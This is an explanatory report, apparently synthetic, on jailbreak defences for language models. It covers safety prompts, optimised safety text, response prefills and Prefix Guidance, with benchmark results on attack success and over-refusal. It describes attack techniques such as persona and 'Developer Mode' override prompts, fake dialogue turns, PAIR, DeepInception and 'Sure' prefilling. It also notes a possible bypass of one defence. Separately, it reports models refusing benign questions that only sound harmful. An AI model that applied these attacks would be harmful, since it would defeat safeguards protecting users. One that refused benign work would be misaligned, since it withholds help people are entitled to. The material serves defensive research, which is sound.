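# Jailbreak defences that add safety text or alter hidden states, and their dependence on what the user writes

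## Jailbreaks, refusals and the two families of defence

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model that has been trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Part of this further training, called safety training, makes the model decline some requests. If someone asks for a bomb recipe, for example, the model replies with an apology instead of a recipe. Such a reply is called a refusal. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 272 studies, sorts jailbreak attacks into twenty-two kinds.

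Developers can filter a model's inputs or outputs, or they can try to change how the model itself responds. Two families of defence take the second approach. One adds words to the text the model reads, and the other alters the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. Most defences in both families depend on telling from a person's words whether a request is harmful. This is difficult because people can disguise a harmful purpose, and they often write alarming requests for innocent reasons.

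### How a chat model reads a conversation

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From this sequence, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A 300-token answer takes 300 such steps, and each prediction depends on all the text before it, including the part of the answer already written.

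A chat template converts a conversation into the single sequence that the model receives. According to *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), the template arranges a system message (standing instructions, usually from whoever runs the service), the user's messages and the assistant's earlier replies in order, with delimiter tokens to mark where one ends and the next begins. The sequence normally ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Templates differ between models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) lists different turn markers for three small open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and notes that Gemma's template has no system role, so a defender who wants to add instructions there has to put them elsewhere.

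The operator's instructions and the user's words reach the model by the same route. Training makes the model tend to give the system message more authority, but a cleverly written user message can outweigh that tendency.

A language model processes incoming tokens through a series of layers, a few dozen in a small model, before making a prediction. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector is called a hidden state, an activation or an internal representation. A model with 32 layers that reads a 200-token conversation computes 6,400 of them. In the usual chat model, a hidden state can draw only on its own token and those before it, so the hidden states near the end of the user's message are the first that can reflect the whole request. Many defences use these hidden states. In *Root Defence Strategies*, Zeng, Shang and colleagues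 (2024) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, on 100 harmful and 100 benign queries. In the five open models they examined, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters, the two groups of queries fell largely on opposite sides of the probe's boundary. The hidden states therefore vary with harmfulness, or at least with whatever distinguished those particular harmful queries from the benign ones.

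### Wording, topic and intent

Suppose a model refuses to explain how to shoplift without getting caught. The user then asks for a scene in a novel where an old thief teaches her apprentice to do it, step by step, and the model writes it. If the scene contains the instructions the model refused to give, the second request was a jailbreak.

Now suppose a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, take this example from OpenAI as a question a model should answer. It shares its topic and some of its words with the thief's question, but the intent, meaning what the person plans to do with the answer, is different.

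A harmless question can be worded in a way that makes it look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) pairs a question about killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, with one about killing a person. The two questions share only the verb. A defence may therefore react to a word, a subject or a purpose, and a low score for harmful answers does not show which.

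Attackers exploit these gaps by changing a request's wording, and sometimes its apparent topic, while keeping its intent. The techniques that Hong and colleagues list include putting the request into a cipher or another language, replacing sensitive terms with euphemisms, splitting the task into innocuous pieces, and placing it in an academic or fictional story.

A thief can also copy the shopkeeper's question word for word. A defence that sees only the message cannot tell the two senders apart, so the defender can only decide whether it would be acceptable to give the answer to everyone likely to send that text.

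### Adding words or changing hidden states

Safety text is any wording that a defender adds to the prompt, or to the start of the answer, to make the model behave safely. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* gives Llama and Qwen a typical system prompt, with instructions to provide helpful, honest answers without harmful, unethical or illegal content. Safety text works because the model uses it as context when predicting every later token. Adding it requires no access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a model from someone else can still do it.

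Defences of this kind are called prefill-based here, but the literature uses "prefill" in two senses. Zeng and colleagues use it for what the model receives before it generates anything, which is the user's query, usually with a system prompt or other text before or after it. Pu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MirrorShield*, likewise apply "prefill-level" to methods that act on the input, including filters that block a prompt outright. In the other sense, a prefill, or response prefill in full, is text fixed in advance as the first words of the model's answer. A defender might open the answer with a sentence about checking the request for harm, and the model would have to continue from it. An attacker with the same access can open it with "Sure", as *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* (2024) describes. In both senses, the model reads the tokens as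 given and did not choose them, but text around the request reaches it as part of the question, while a response prefill reaches it as something it has apparently already said.

Representation-level defences read or change a model's hidden states, or train the model so that its hidden states change. Some use steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. This vector often lies along a refusal direction, a direction in which the hidden states for refused and answered requests differ on average. Other defences change the model's weights beforehand. Both approaches require access to the model's internals, so in practice the defender is a developer working on its own model or a researcher working on an open-weight one.

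Zeng and colleagues class methods that refine the prompt's representation as prefill-level defences, together with methods that add safety text, because both depend mainly on the user's input to detect harm. This report instead groups defences by where they intervene, in the text or in the hidden states, because the two mechanisms can fail for different reasons.

### Two rates

The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that obtain harmful content, as scored by a stated judge. If a test has n attempts, and Y is 1 for an attempt whose answer the judge marks harmful and 0 otherwise, then

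attack success rate = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n.

The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model refuses. For example, a hypothetical model might give harmful answers to 80 of 200 jailbreak attempts, an attack success rate of 40%, and refuse 10 of 250 benign questions, an over-refusal rate of 4%. If a defence reduces the harmful answers to 10 but raises the benign refusals to 60, the rates become 5% and 24%. Whether that is an improvement depends on who uses the model and for what. The attack success rate alone is not enough to judge the defence, since a model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%.

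A low attack success rate can also mean that the attack confused the model. Hong and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Ministral-8B, a small open model, and it gave harmful answers to 55.2% of them when asked plainly. When sixteen attacks were used to rewrite the requests, the average fell to 24.8%. In matched cases from their tests, models that had answered a plain request could not understand the same request when it was written as code, reversed text or pictures built from characters. A more capable model may not have this difficulty.

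### Three sets of innocent questions

Ordinary questions rarely trigger refusals, so researchers who want to measure over-refusal write benign requests that resemble harmful ones. Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 by hand for each of ten kinds of resemblance. These kinds include words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violence in video games, definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters. They also made small edits to these requests to create 200 unsafe counterparts, which are used to detect models that answer everything.

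To build OKTest for *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) compiled more than a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions using them, and checked the results by hand.

OR-Bench is far larger and was built almost entirely automatically. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write harmful prompts in ten categories and then rewrite each into five prompts meant to sound harmful but be safe. GPT-4-turbo, Llama-3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they voted that it was unsafe, another model answered it, and the benchmark still included the prompt if the three models judged the answer safe.

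| Test set | Benign prompts | Harmful prompts for contrast | Who wrote the benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 200 | researchers, with some help from GPT-4 |
| OKTest | 300, plus 50 held out | none | GPT-4, with manual checks |
| OR-Bench | 80,000, with a hard subset of about 1,000 | 600 | Mixtral 8x7B, with three models as moderators |

XSTest, OKTest and OR-Bench each have limitations. XSTest consists of single short English questions, and Cui and colleagues found it too easy by 2024, when Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of it properly. OKTest focuses on sensitive words, so it is less useful for testing requests that raise a delicate topic in mild language. OR-Bench contains some mislabelled prompts. Measured against expert labels, its moderators accepted 16% of toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of the rewrites were toxic to begin with, 1.8% of the accepted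 prompts would be toxic, or roughly 1,450 of the 80,000, though they put the true starting share below 10%. OR-Bench's hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models of the time had already refused, so it is good for comparing models but cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary users meet a refusal.

### Who decides what counts as a refusal

The simplest way to score an answer is to search it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The alternative is a judge model, a second language model instructed to classify the answer. The two methods give different results in predictable cases. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, it said it was sorry to hear about the hamster and then helped, but phrase matching counted this as a refusal. The opposite error occurs when an answer opens with a stern warning, goes on to give dangerous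 instructions, and is counted as a refusal.

Partial refusals also make refusal rates harder to measure. Röttger and colleagues put their 250 safe questions to Llama 2, a 2023 model, with its original system prompt and graded the answers by hand. They found that 38% were full refusals and another 21.6% mixed refusal with an answer. Phrase matching classed 48.4% of the same answers as refusals, while GPT-4 as judge classed 30.4% as full refusals and 5.6% as partial. The five model set-ups they tested ranked in the same order under all three methods, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons of percentages across studies. Newer models with more uniform refusals may also be easier to score. On samples from OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues found that phrase matching and GPT-4 differed by only 2.4% for a version of GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for Llama-3-70B.

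The choice of judge can affect measured attack success more than anything else. The widely used HarmBench judge takes a description of the harmful behaviour along with the model's answer. Hong and colleagues ran it twice on the same saved answers to an attack that disguises requests as role descriptions. When given the original request as the description, it marked between 3% and 18% of the answers harmful, depending on which model had helped write the attack. When given the disguised version, it marked between 83% and 94% harmful. Another judge, given only the answers, marked between 27% and 61% harmful. Hong and colleagues have not yet compared these verdicts with human ones, so their data can't show which were most accurate.

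### Acting on every request or only on some

A defence that acts on every request also acts on benign ones. A safety prompt, for example, is added to a question about killing a Python process as well as to one about killing a person. Shi and colleagues found that such a prompt made two 7-billion-parameter models give more weight to words like "kill" when classifying sentences as safe or unsafe. Cui and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones. This is a strong association, though some of it may come from the way they chose the hard prompts.

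The obvious remedy is to act selectively, but the defence then needs a gate, a part that decides for each request whether to intervene, or how strongly. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (Wong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a steering method that is applied when the system detects an unsafe prompt. Detection then becomes the hard part, and it brings back the confusion of wording, topic and intent that the defence was supposed to overcome. The success of most of these defences depends on whether the gate can spare benign requests and still catch disguised harmful ones.

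Even a good gate wrongly flags many benign requests, because most requests are benign. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, and a gate flags 90% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. It flags 18 harmful requests and about 200 benign ones. It misses two harmful requests, and the people who sent the other 18 can reword them and try again.

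## Safety text added around the user's request

The simplest defences add the same safety text to every request, with no gate, so the model must decide which requests to refuse. Researchers still compare new defences with four handwritten versions from 2023 and early 2024. The least demanding reminds the model to behave responsibly, and the most demanding has it write down what the user wants before it answers.

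### The self-reminder

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placed the user's message between two reminders. The first begins "You should be a responsible ChatGPT and should not generate harmful or misleading content!", followed by a request for a responsible answer. The second repeats the reminder after the user's message. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) still uses the same wording as a baseline.

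Many jailbreaks at the time told ChatGPT to play a character with no rules, including 57 of the 58 that Xie and colleagues tested. The researchers reasoned that if a user's message can put the model into one mode, text outside the message can put it into another mode first. To test this, they combined each of the 58 jailbreaks with each of ten harmful instructions, for 580 attempts.

In these 2023 tests, the attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4, and from 14.2% to 5.0% on Llama 2. On Vicuna, an open model whose developers had put little emphasis on safety, it fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues conclude that a reminder helps only if training has already taught the model to behave safely. On ChatGPT, a reminder before the user's message worked better than one after it, and using both worked best.

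The effect also depended on what the user wrote. Openly criminal instructions were easier to stop than requests for misinformation, perhaps because the criminal instructions contain words such as "blackmail". The reminder was much less effective against a message containing a fake exchange. In one test, the attacker tried to make ChatGPT reveal email addresses by writing a jailbreak, then a reply in ChatGPT's name accepting it, and then the real question. For addresses at Enron, the reminder cut this attack's success rate only from 93.2% to 80.0%, while it cut the success rate of an ordinary jailbreak with the same aim from 62.6% to 21.0%.

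Xie and colleagues looked for side effects on twelve standard language tasks, such as translation and summarising news. Most scores barely changed, but these tasks don't measure over-refusal.

### Refusal demonstrations

In-context defence, also from 2023, uses examples instead of instructions. Language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts, so the defender puts a few harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) tested the method with two such pairs in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*.

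The model then has to infer a rule from the pairs. Two refusals are consistent with "refuse harmful requests", but also with "refuse requests that resemble these" or simply "refuse", because none of the examples shows a request that the model should answer.

### Goal prioritisation

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) object that a reminder emphasizes safety but doesn't specify what to do when safety and helpfulness conflict. Their prompt begins with an instruction to put safety first, refuse if an answer could cause harm, and otherwise help as fully as possible.

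Two worked examples come next. In the first, a user asks how to get good grades, and the model writes a short note that the query is safe, followed by a long list of study tips. In the second, a user asks how to handle a bomb threat, then tells the model to forget that and explain how to make a bomb. The model identifies the harm in its note and refuses. The real request comes after the examples. The model has to write its own note, labelled as internal thoughts, before its final response, and the developer can hide the note from the user.

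Zhang and colleagues combined 50 jailbreaks with 20 harmful questions and used a small trained classifier to judge the responses. They also counted refusals on XSTest's benign questions. The table shows results for five of the seven models they tested, all of which are now old.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation | XSTest refusals: no defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
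|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% | 17.2% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4 | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% | 17.2% | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% | 42.8% | 71.2% | 35.6% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% | 9.6% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% | 35.6% | 79.6% | 56.0% |

The self-reminder again worked on GPT-3.5 and did little for Vicuna, which is useful confirmation because this group was promoting a different defence. But the models also refused more benign questions, a drawback that the 2023 language tasks had not shown. Averaged over all seven models, refusals on XSTest rose from 23.9% to 51.4% with the self-reminder and to 36.3% with goal prioritisation.

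On GPT-3.5, removing the examples from the prompt raised the attack success rate from 3.6% to 10.8%, and removing the notes instead raised it to 10.5%. Larger models benefited more from the prompt, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. For Llama 2, they added an instruction not to be overly conservative or judge by "only some words", but the 7B model still refused more than half of the benign questions.

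They also applied this idea when training Llama 2 base models. Each harmful request appeared twice in the training data, once with an instruction to put safety first and a refusal as the target, and once with an instruction to put helpfulness first and a harmful answer as the target. With only a short safety-first instruction, the trained 13B model had an attack success rate of 6.6%, compared with 20.3% after ordinary safety training. Because the model has also learned to comply with harmful requests when told to put helpfulness first, the operator needs to keep control of the priority instruction.

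### Intention analysis

A user who wants shoplifting instructions may ask for them as a scene in a novel. Intention analysis requires the model to state what the request is really for before responding. *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (2024) does this with two prompts. The first contains the request and an instruction to identify its essential intention. In the wording that Yeo and colleagues reproduce, the model must pay attention to safety, ethics and legality, and must not answer yet. The second prompt contains the request, the stated intention and an instruction to answer within the model's safety rules. Another version saves computation by putting both steps into a single prompt.

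The 2024 paper reports consistent and significant safety gains across several models while preserving general helpfulness. It attributes the gains to the models' weaker tendency to follow the jailbreak's instructions.

However, the attacker's text is already in the model's context when the model states the intention. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, gives an example in which the single-prompt version fails. The user's message first tells the model to disregard its earlier directives, then sets up a "Developer Mode" character and demands only that character's output. In tests on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, intention analysis matched or slightly beat the rival defence on some attacks but did poorly against AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, which automatically generate elaborate jailbreak prompts.

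Yeo and colleagues likewise found that the stated intention often missed the hidden harm. They also fine-tuned a model on harmful answers, as an attacker with access to training might, and found that it could correctly identify the harm in a request and still answer it.

### Text found by optimisation

A defender with access to a model's weights can search for safety text instead of writing it. Suppose the defender has a set of harmful requests H, each paired with a refusal r, and a set of benign requests B, each paired with a helpful answer y. The search looks for the safety text s that minimises

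L(s) = λ_H × average over H of [−log p(r | x, s)] + λ_B × average over B of [−log p(y | x, s)].

x is the request, and p(r | x, s) is the probability that the model writes the refusal r after reading x and s. The quantity −log p is close to zero when the model is almost certain to write the target text, and grows as that becomes less likely. Minimising the first term therefore makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests, and minimising the second preserves its answers to benign ones. The weights λ_H and λ_B set the balance between the two terms. If λ_B were zero, text that made the model refuse everything would be a perfect solution.

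A defender can search for safety text over either tokens or embeddings, the vectors a model turns tokens into before its first layer. In prompt tuning, the defender adjusts a few of these vectors directly, and the result may not correspond to any words. Text made of tokens is harder to search for, but anyone can paste it into a prompt once it is found.

Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, describe three earlier methods of this kind, all from 2024. Prompt adversarial tuning finds a prefix of tokens, using both attacks and benign requests. Directed representation optimisation tunes embeddings so that the hidden states of harmful requests move along the refusal direction and those of benign requests move the opposite way. Robust prompt optimisation finds a suffix of tokens by playing the attacker as well. In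 simplified form, it seeks

the minimum over s of the maximum over a of [−log p(r | x, a, s)],

where a is text that the attacker adds. The search alternates between the attack text that makes refusal least likely and the safety text that makes it likely again.

Obidov and colleagues retested all three methods on five open models, using 230 prompts for each of nine attacks and 500 benign prompts that sound harmful, such as a student who "bombed" a test asking for help with an apology. On Vicuna-13B, robust prompt optimisation cut the average attack success rate from 35.4% to 3.0%, but the share of benign prompts that the model answered properly fell from 90.9% to 11.8%. On OpenChat, a weakly aligned model, the same method barely changed the attack success rate (71.2% before, 71.4% after). All three methods also lowered Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.5% to between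 42.8% and 47.7%. Obidov and colleagues were proposing a competing defence, and may not have got the best results out of the older ones.

### Why fixed text cannot discriminate by itself

Fixed safety text is the same for every request, so any difference in how the model responds to two requests must come from the requests and the model. If the text only made refusal more likely across the board, the model would refuse harmless requests more often too.

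If a model refuses a request with probability p, the log-odds of refusal are log(p / (1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of refusal, and negative values mean that the model will probably answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some safety text adds 2 to the log-odds for every request:

| Invented request | Log-odds before | Refused before | Log-odds after | Refused after |
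|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but disguised | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| Benign but alarming | −1.5 | 18% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Benign and ordinary | −8 | 0.03% | −6 | 0.2% |

The safety text stops many more disguised attacks, but it also blocks most of the benign requests that sound alarming. Stronger wording doesn't help, because it shifts the harmful request and the alarming benign one equally, leaving them 0.5 apart in log-odds of refusal. To make the model refuse the harmful request 90% of the time, the text would have to add about 3.2 to the log-odds, and the model would then refuse the alarming benign request about 85% of the time. The refusal rate for the ordinary request hardly changes, so testing a defence only on everyday tasks can miss this side effect.

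The model processes real safety text together with the request, so the effect is not a constant shift. The same sentence can have a large effect on one request and none on another, or even push two requests in opposite directions. On Vicuna-7B, for example, goal prioritisation reduced both successful attacks and refusals of benign questions, which no constant shift could do. But the improvement depended on how the model interpreted each request, and the same prompt raised benign refusals on the other six models.

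### Safety text generated for each request

Obidov and colleagues' method, Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization, generates a different embedding for each request. They first find the layer where the hidden states of harmful and benign prompts differ most, which was roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the way through each model. A small neural network takes the hidden state of the request's last token at that layer and outputs one vector, which the software inserts as an extra position after the request. The remaining layers process this vector like another token, and the software reuses it for every token of the answer.

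Training changes only the small network, using the two-part objective above. The method is a hybrid, since it adds something to the prompt but works inside the model. To test whether adapting to the request matters, Obidov and colleagues also trained a single fixed vector on the same data and inserted it at the same layer.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Fixed vector | Generated vector | Benign prompts answered: no defence | Fixed vector | Generated vector |
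|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.8% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 94.5% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 59.5% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 91.5% | 86.8% | 94.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 47.2% | 0.7% | 90.9% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 9.6% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 93.2% |
| OpenChat 7B | 71.2% | 79.3% | 1.0% | 96.5% | 99.0% | 95.6% |

The fixed vector behaved much like the constant shift in the invented example. It made DeepSeek more cautious with both harmful and benign prompts, and made Llama 3, Vicuna and OpenChat more permissive with both. With the generated vector, attacks succeeded far less often on all five models, and the models answered benign prompts about as often as before or more often.

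These results are strong, but they come only from the authors' own tests. The training data contained examples of only two of the nine attacks, so the defence generalised to unfamiliar ones. However, all nine attacks are older than the defence, and none was designed to fool the small network. The network's only input is a hidden state from the end of the user's message, so an attacker who can make that hidden state look benign should be able to bypass the defence.

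### The handwritten defences on newer models

In 2025, Yeo and colleagues tested three of the handwritten defences as baselines for their own fine-tuned defence. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-mini on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful jailbreak.

They used attacks that took different amounts of effort. DeepInception puts the request into a fixed template for a story within a story. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request, receives the target's answer and a score for it, and tries again. The adaptive attack combines a handwritten template with a search for a string of tokens that makes refusal less likely. They also ran prefilling attacks on the two open models, but OpenAI's service did not allow them.

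| Model | Attack | No defence | Refusal demonstrations | Self-reminder | Intention analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 91% | 48% | 32% |
| | DeepInception | 49% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| | Adaptive | 90% | 91% | 82% | 17% |
| | Prefilling | 41% | 32% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 100% | 97% | 89% |
| | DeepInception | 63% | 68% | 11% | 0% |
| | Adaptive | 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |
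| | Prefilling | 56% | 51% | 32% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 94% | 74% | 60% |
| | DeepInception | 86% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| | Adaptive | 63% | 12% | 36% | 48% |

Refusal demonstrations were the weakest of the three overall. On Qwen they changed no rate by more than five points, and some of those changes were in the wrong direction. But they did best against the adaptive attack on GPT-4.1-mini, so the ranking depends on the model and the attack.

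All three defences look worse here than in the earlier papers, partly because the attackers had more chances. PAIR could make up to 45 attempts at each instruction, and one success was enough. Xie and colleagues had counted every attempt separately, but repeated attempts are realistic.

Yeo and colleagues report that the self-reminder produced high refusal rates on XSTest with Llama, and that intention analysis, which mentions safety in both of its prompts, also led to many refusals. When a student asked how to "smash" an exam, the baseline defences either refused or assumed the question was about cheating.

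Two of the defences sharply lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on GPQA, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test. The model scored 61.8% without a defence, 34.4% with refusal demonstrations and 27.7% with the self-reminder, which is close to guessing among four options. Yeo and colleagues don't explain the drop. Neither of the two open models lost more than about two points with these defences.

### Sensitivity to wording

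Small changes to safety text can affect the results. Xie and colleagues tried versions of their reminder that warned or praised the model, and praise worked slightly better. The attacker's wording also matters. The same researchers wrote two attacks that told ChatGPT, in different words, to ignore outside instructions, and the attacks had different success rates.

Zhang and colleagues claim that goal prioritisation does not depend on its exact wording. They tested seven versions, some with different examples and some with a rephrased instruction. On GPT-3.5, the attack success rate averaged 4.5% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, which supports the claim. On Vicuna-13B, it averaged 22.5% with a standard deviation of 5.8 points, so two reasonable wordings could easily differ by ten points. The original wording did slightly better than average on both models. A published result for one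 prompt may therefore slightly overstate how well the defence works, especially on a weaker model.

### Demonstrations built on "however"

Refusal demonstrations are weak against an attacker who fixes the first words of the answer, because they show the model how to refuse only from the start. *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning* tested a different pattern in 2024. In its demonstrations, the answer to a harmful question starts by agreeing, with an opening like "Sure", then continues with "however" and a refusal, so the model sees how to refuse after such an opening.

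The paper tested nine small open models while fixing the first six tokens of each answer. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, a judge model marked 92.5% of Vicuna-7B's answers harmful without a defence, 93.7% with refusal demonstrations and 15.2% with "however" demonstrations. For Falcon-11B, the figures were 94.2%, 63.7% and 0.2%. Mistral-7B's rate fell much less, from 95.4% to 84.8%, or to 63.1% when the demonstrations used varied phrasings. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 2 to 16 made the "however" demonstrations more effective but barely helped the refusal demonstrations.

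The protection did not carry over reliably to other requests. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the "however" demonstrations had almost no effect on Vicuna-7B (68.2% without them, 68.7% with them). The paper concludes that the method is often sensitive to how closely the demonstrations resemble the user's text. The protection also weakened when the attacker combined the fixed opening with instructions in the request, such as playing a character or avoiding words of refusal. With the varied demonstrations, these combined attacks on Vicuna-7B succeeded 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 10% for the fixed opening alone.

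The demonstrations also made most of the models over-defensive, and larger models did no better. The paper suggests that sentences of this kind are too rare in pretraining data. A simpler possible explanation is that every demonstration ends in a refusal, so none shows a request for which the model should continue after "Sure".

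## Safety text placed at the start of the model's answer

A defender can also put safety text in a response prefill, the fixed first words of the model's answer. If x is the request, s the fixed opening and y₁, y₂, … the tokens that follow, then

p(y | x, s) = p(y₁ | x, s) × p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, s, y₁, y₂) × …

The probability of every later token depends on the opening s. An answer that starts with "I'm sorry, but I cannot" seldom goes on to give a recipe, because text with that opening seldom contains one.

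### Why the first words carry so much weight

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured the effect of a fixed opening alone by using base models, which can continue text but have had no safety training. When Llama-2-7B answered 330 harmful instructions without a fixed opening, GPT-4 judged 68.6% of its answers harmful. Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1%, and reduced Gemma-7B's rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. With the shorter opening "I apologize", about 14% of each model's answers were harmful. Because all the instructions were harmful, the experiment shows how strongly an opening pushes a model towards refusal, but not whether the model can still distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

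Safety training seems to take the same shortcut. The safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. Qi and colleagues then gave trained models and their base versions the same harmful answers to read, and compared their predictions for the next token at each position k:

D_KL( p_trained(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ‖ p_base(· | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁) ).

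This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two models make identical predictions and grows as they differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Training had mostly changed how answers begin, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. They suggest this happens partly because people who write training examples rarely start a harmful answer and then break it off. They also point to reinforcement learning, which scores a model on its own answers. A model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for it.

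The finding explains why defenders are interested in the start of the answer and why attackers put "Sure" there. But it comes from models released in 2023 and 2024, and later training may affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training schedule that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did.

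### Prefix Guidance

A chatbot that opened every answer with a refusal would be useless. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prefix Guidance*, therefore use the refusal opening as a test:

1. The software fixes an opening such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and the model writes the next 50 tokens.
2. A classifier reads those tokens and decides whether they name a real harm or invent some other excuse.
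3. If they name a harm, the model finishes the refusal and the user receives it.
4. If they give an excuse, the software deletes everything written so far, and the model answers the original request without the opening.

The method relies on models generating different reasons for different requests. Given a harmful prompt, Vicuna continued the opening with text describing the request as unethical and illegal. When a benign prompt asked for three topics related to fitness, it generated the reason that the list it had received was incomplete.

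The defender chooses the opening separately for each model. Zhao and colleagues cut the model's usual refusal to different lengths and tried each version on 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. They kept the version that produced the fewest continuations of the wrong kind. For Vicuna this was "I'm sorry, but I cannot", and for Llama 2 it was just "I". The classifier is a fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. Zhao and colleagues took its training data from Vicuna's continuations for 1,550 harmful and 1,550 ordinary instructions. They drew the ordinary instructions at random from a general collection, so few of these probably sounded alarming.

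The defence was tested on three 7-billion-parameter models, using five attacks and 50 harmful queries. Attack success was judged by phrase matching, and GPT-4o mini scored each answer's harmfulness from 1 (harmless) to 5. GPT-4o mini also rated the usefulness of answers to 800 ordinary instructions from the Just-Eval benchmark, out of 5.

| Model | Average attack success: before | After | Average harm score: before | After | Just-Eval: before | After |
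|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 94.4% | 12.8% | 4.40 | 1.36 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Llama 2 | 8.8% | 0.8% | 1.47 | 1.06 | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Guanaco | 89.6% | 16.0% | 3.92 | 2.32 | 3.71 | 3.52 |

Most of the remaining successes on Vicuna came from ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it in a task such as completing code or a passage of text. It still worked 54% of the time, while the other four attacks worked 2% to 4%. Zhao and colleagues reused attack prompts from earlier projects, so no attacker had tried to get around this defence.

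Vicuna's helpfulness score on Just-Eval fell from 4.36 to 4.10. If the whole drop came from refusals that scored 1, the defence refused about 8% of the benign requests. This is a rough estimate, since some of the drop may be noise in the ratings.

Even for a benign request, the defence generates and discards up to 50 tokens and runs the classifier. Discarding 50 tokens adds about a sixth to the generation steps for a 300-token answer, and the user sees nothing until the check is over. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this overhead is considerable.

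### Two requests traced through the procedure

Take the two shoplifting requests again, the thief's scene in a novel and the shopkeeper's question. The continuations below are invented.

| Request | Continuation of "I'm sorry, but I cannot" | Classifier's verdict | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief's scene | "… help with theft, which is illegal" | harm | a refusal |
| Thief's scene | "… write this without knowing the characters' names" | excuse | the scene, with the instructions |
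| Shopkeeper's question | "… list methods without knowing what you sell" | excuse | a normal answer |
| Shopkeeper's question | "… discuss shoplifting, which is illegal" | harm | a refusal |

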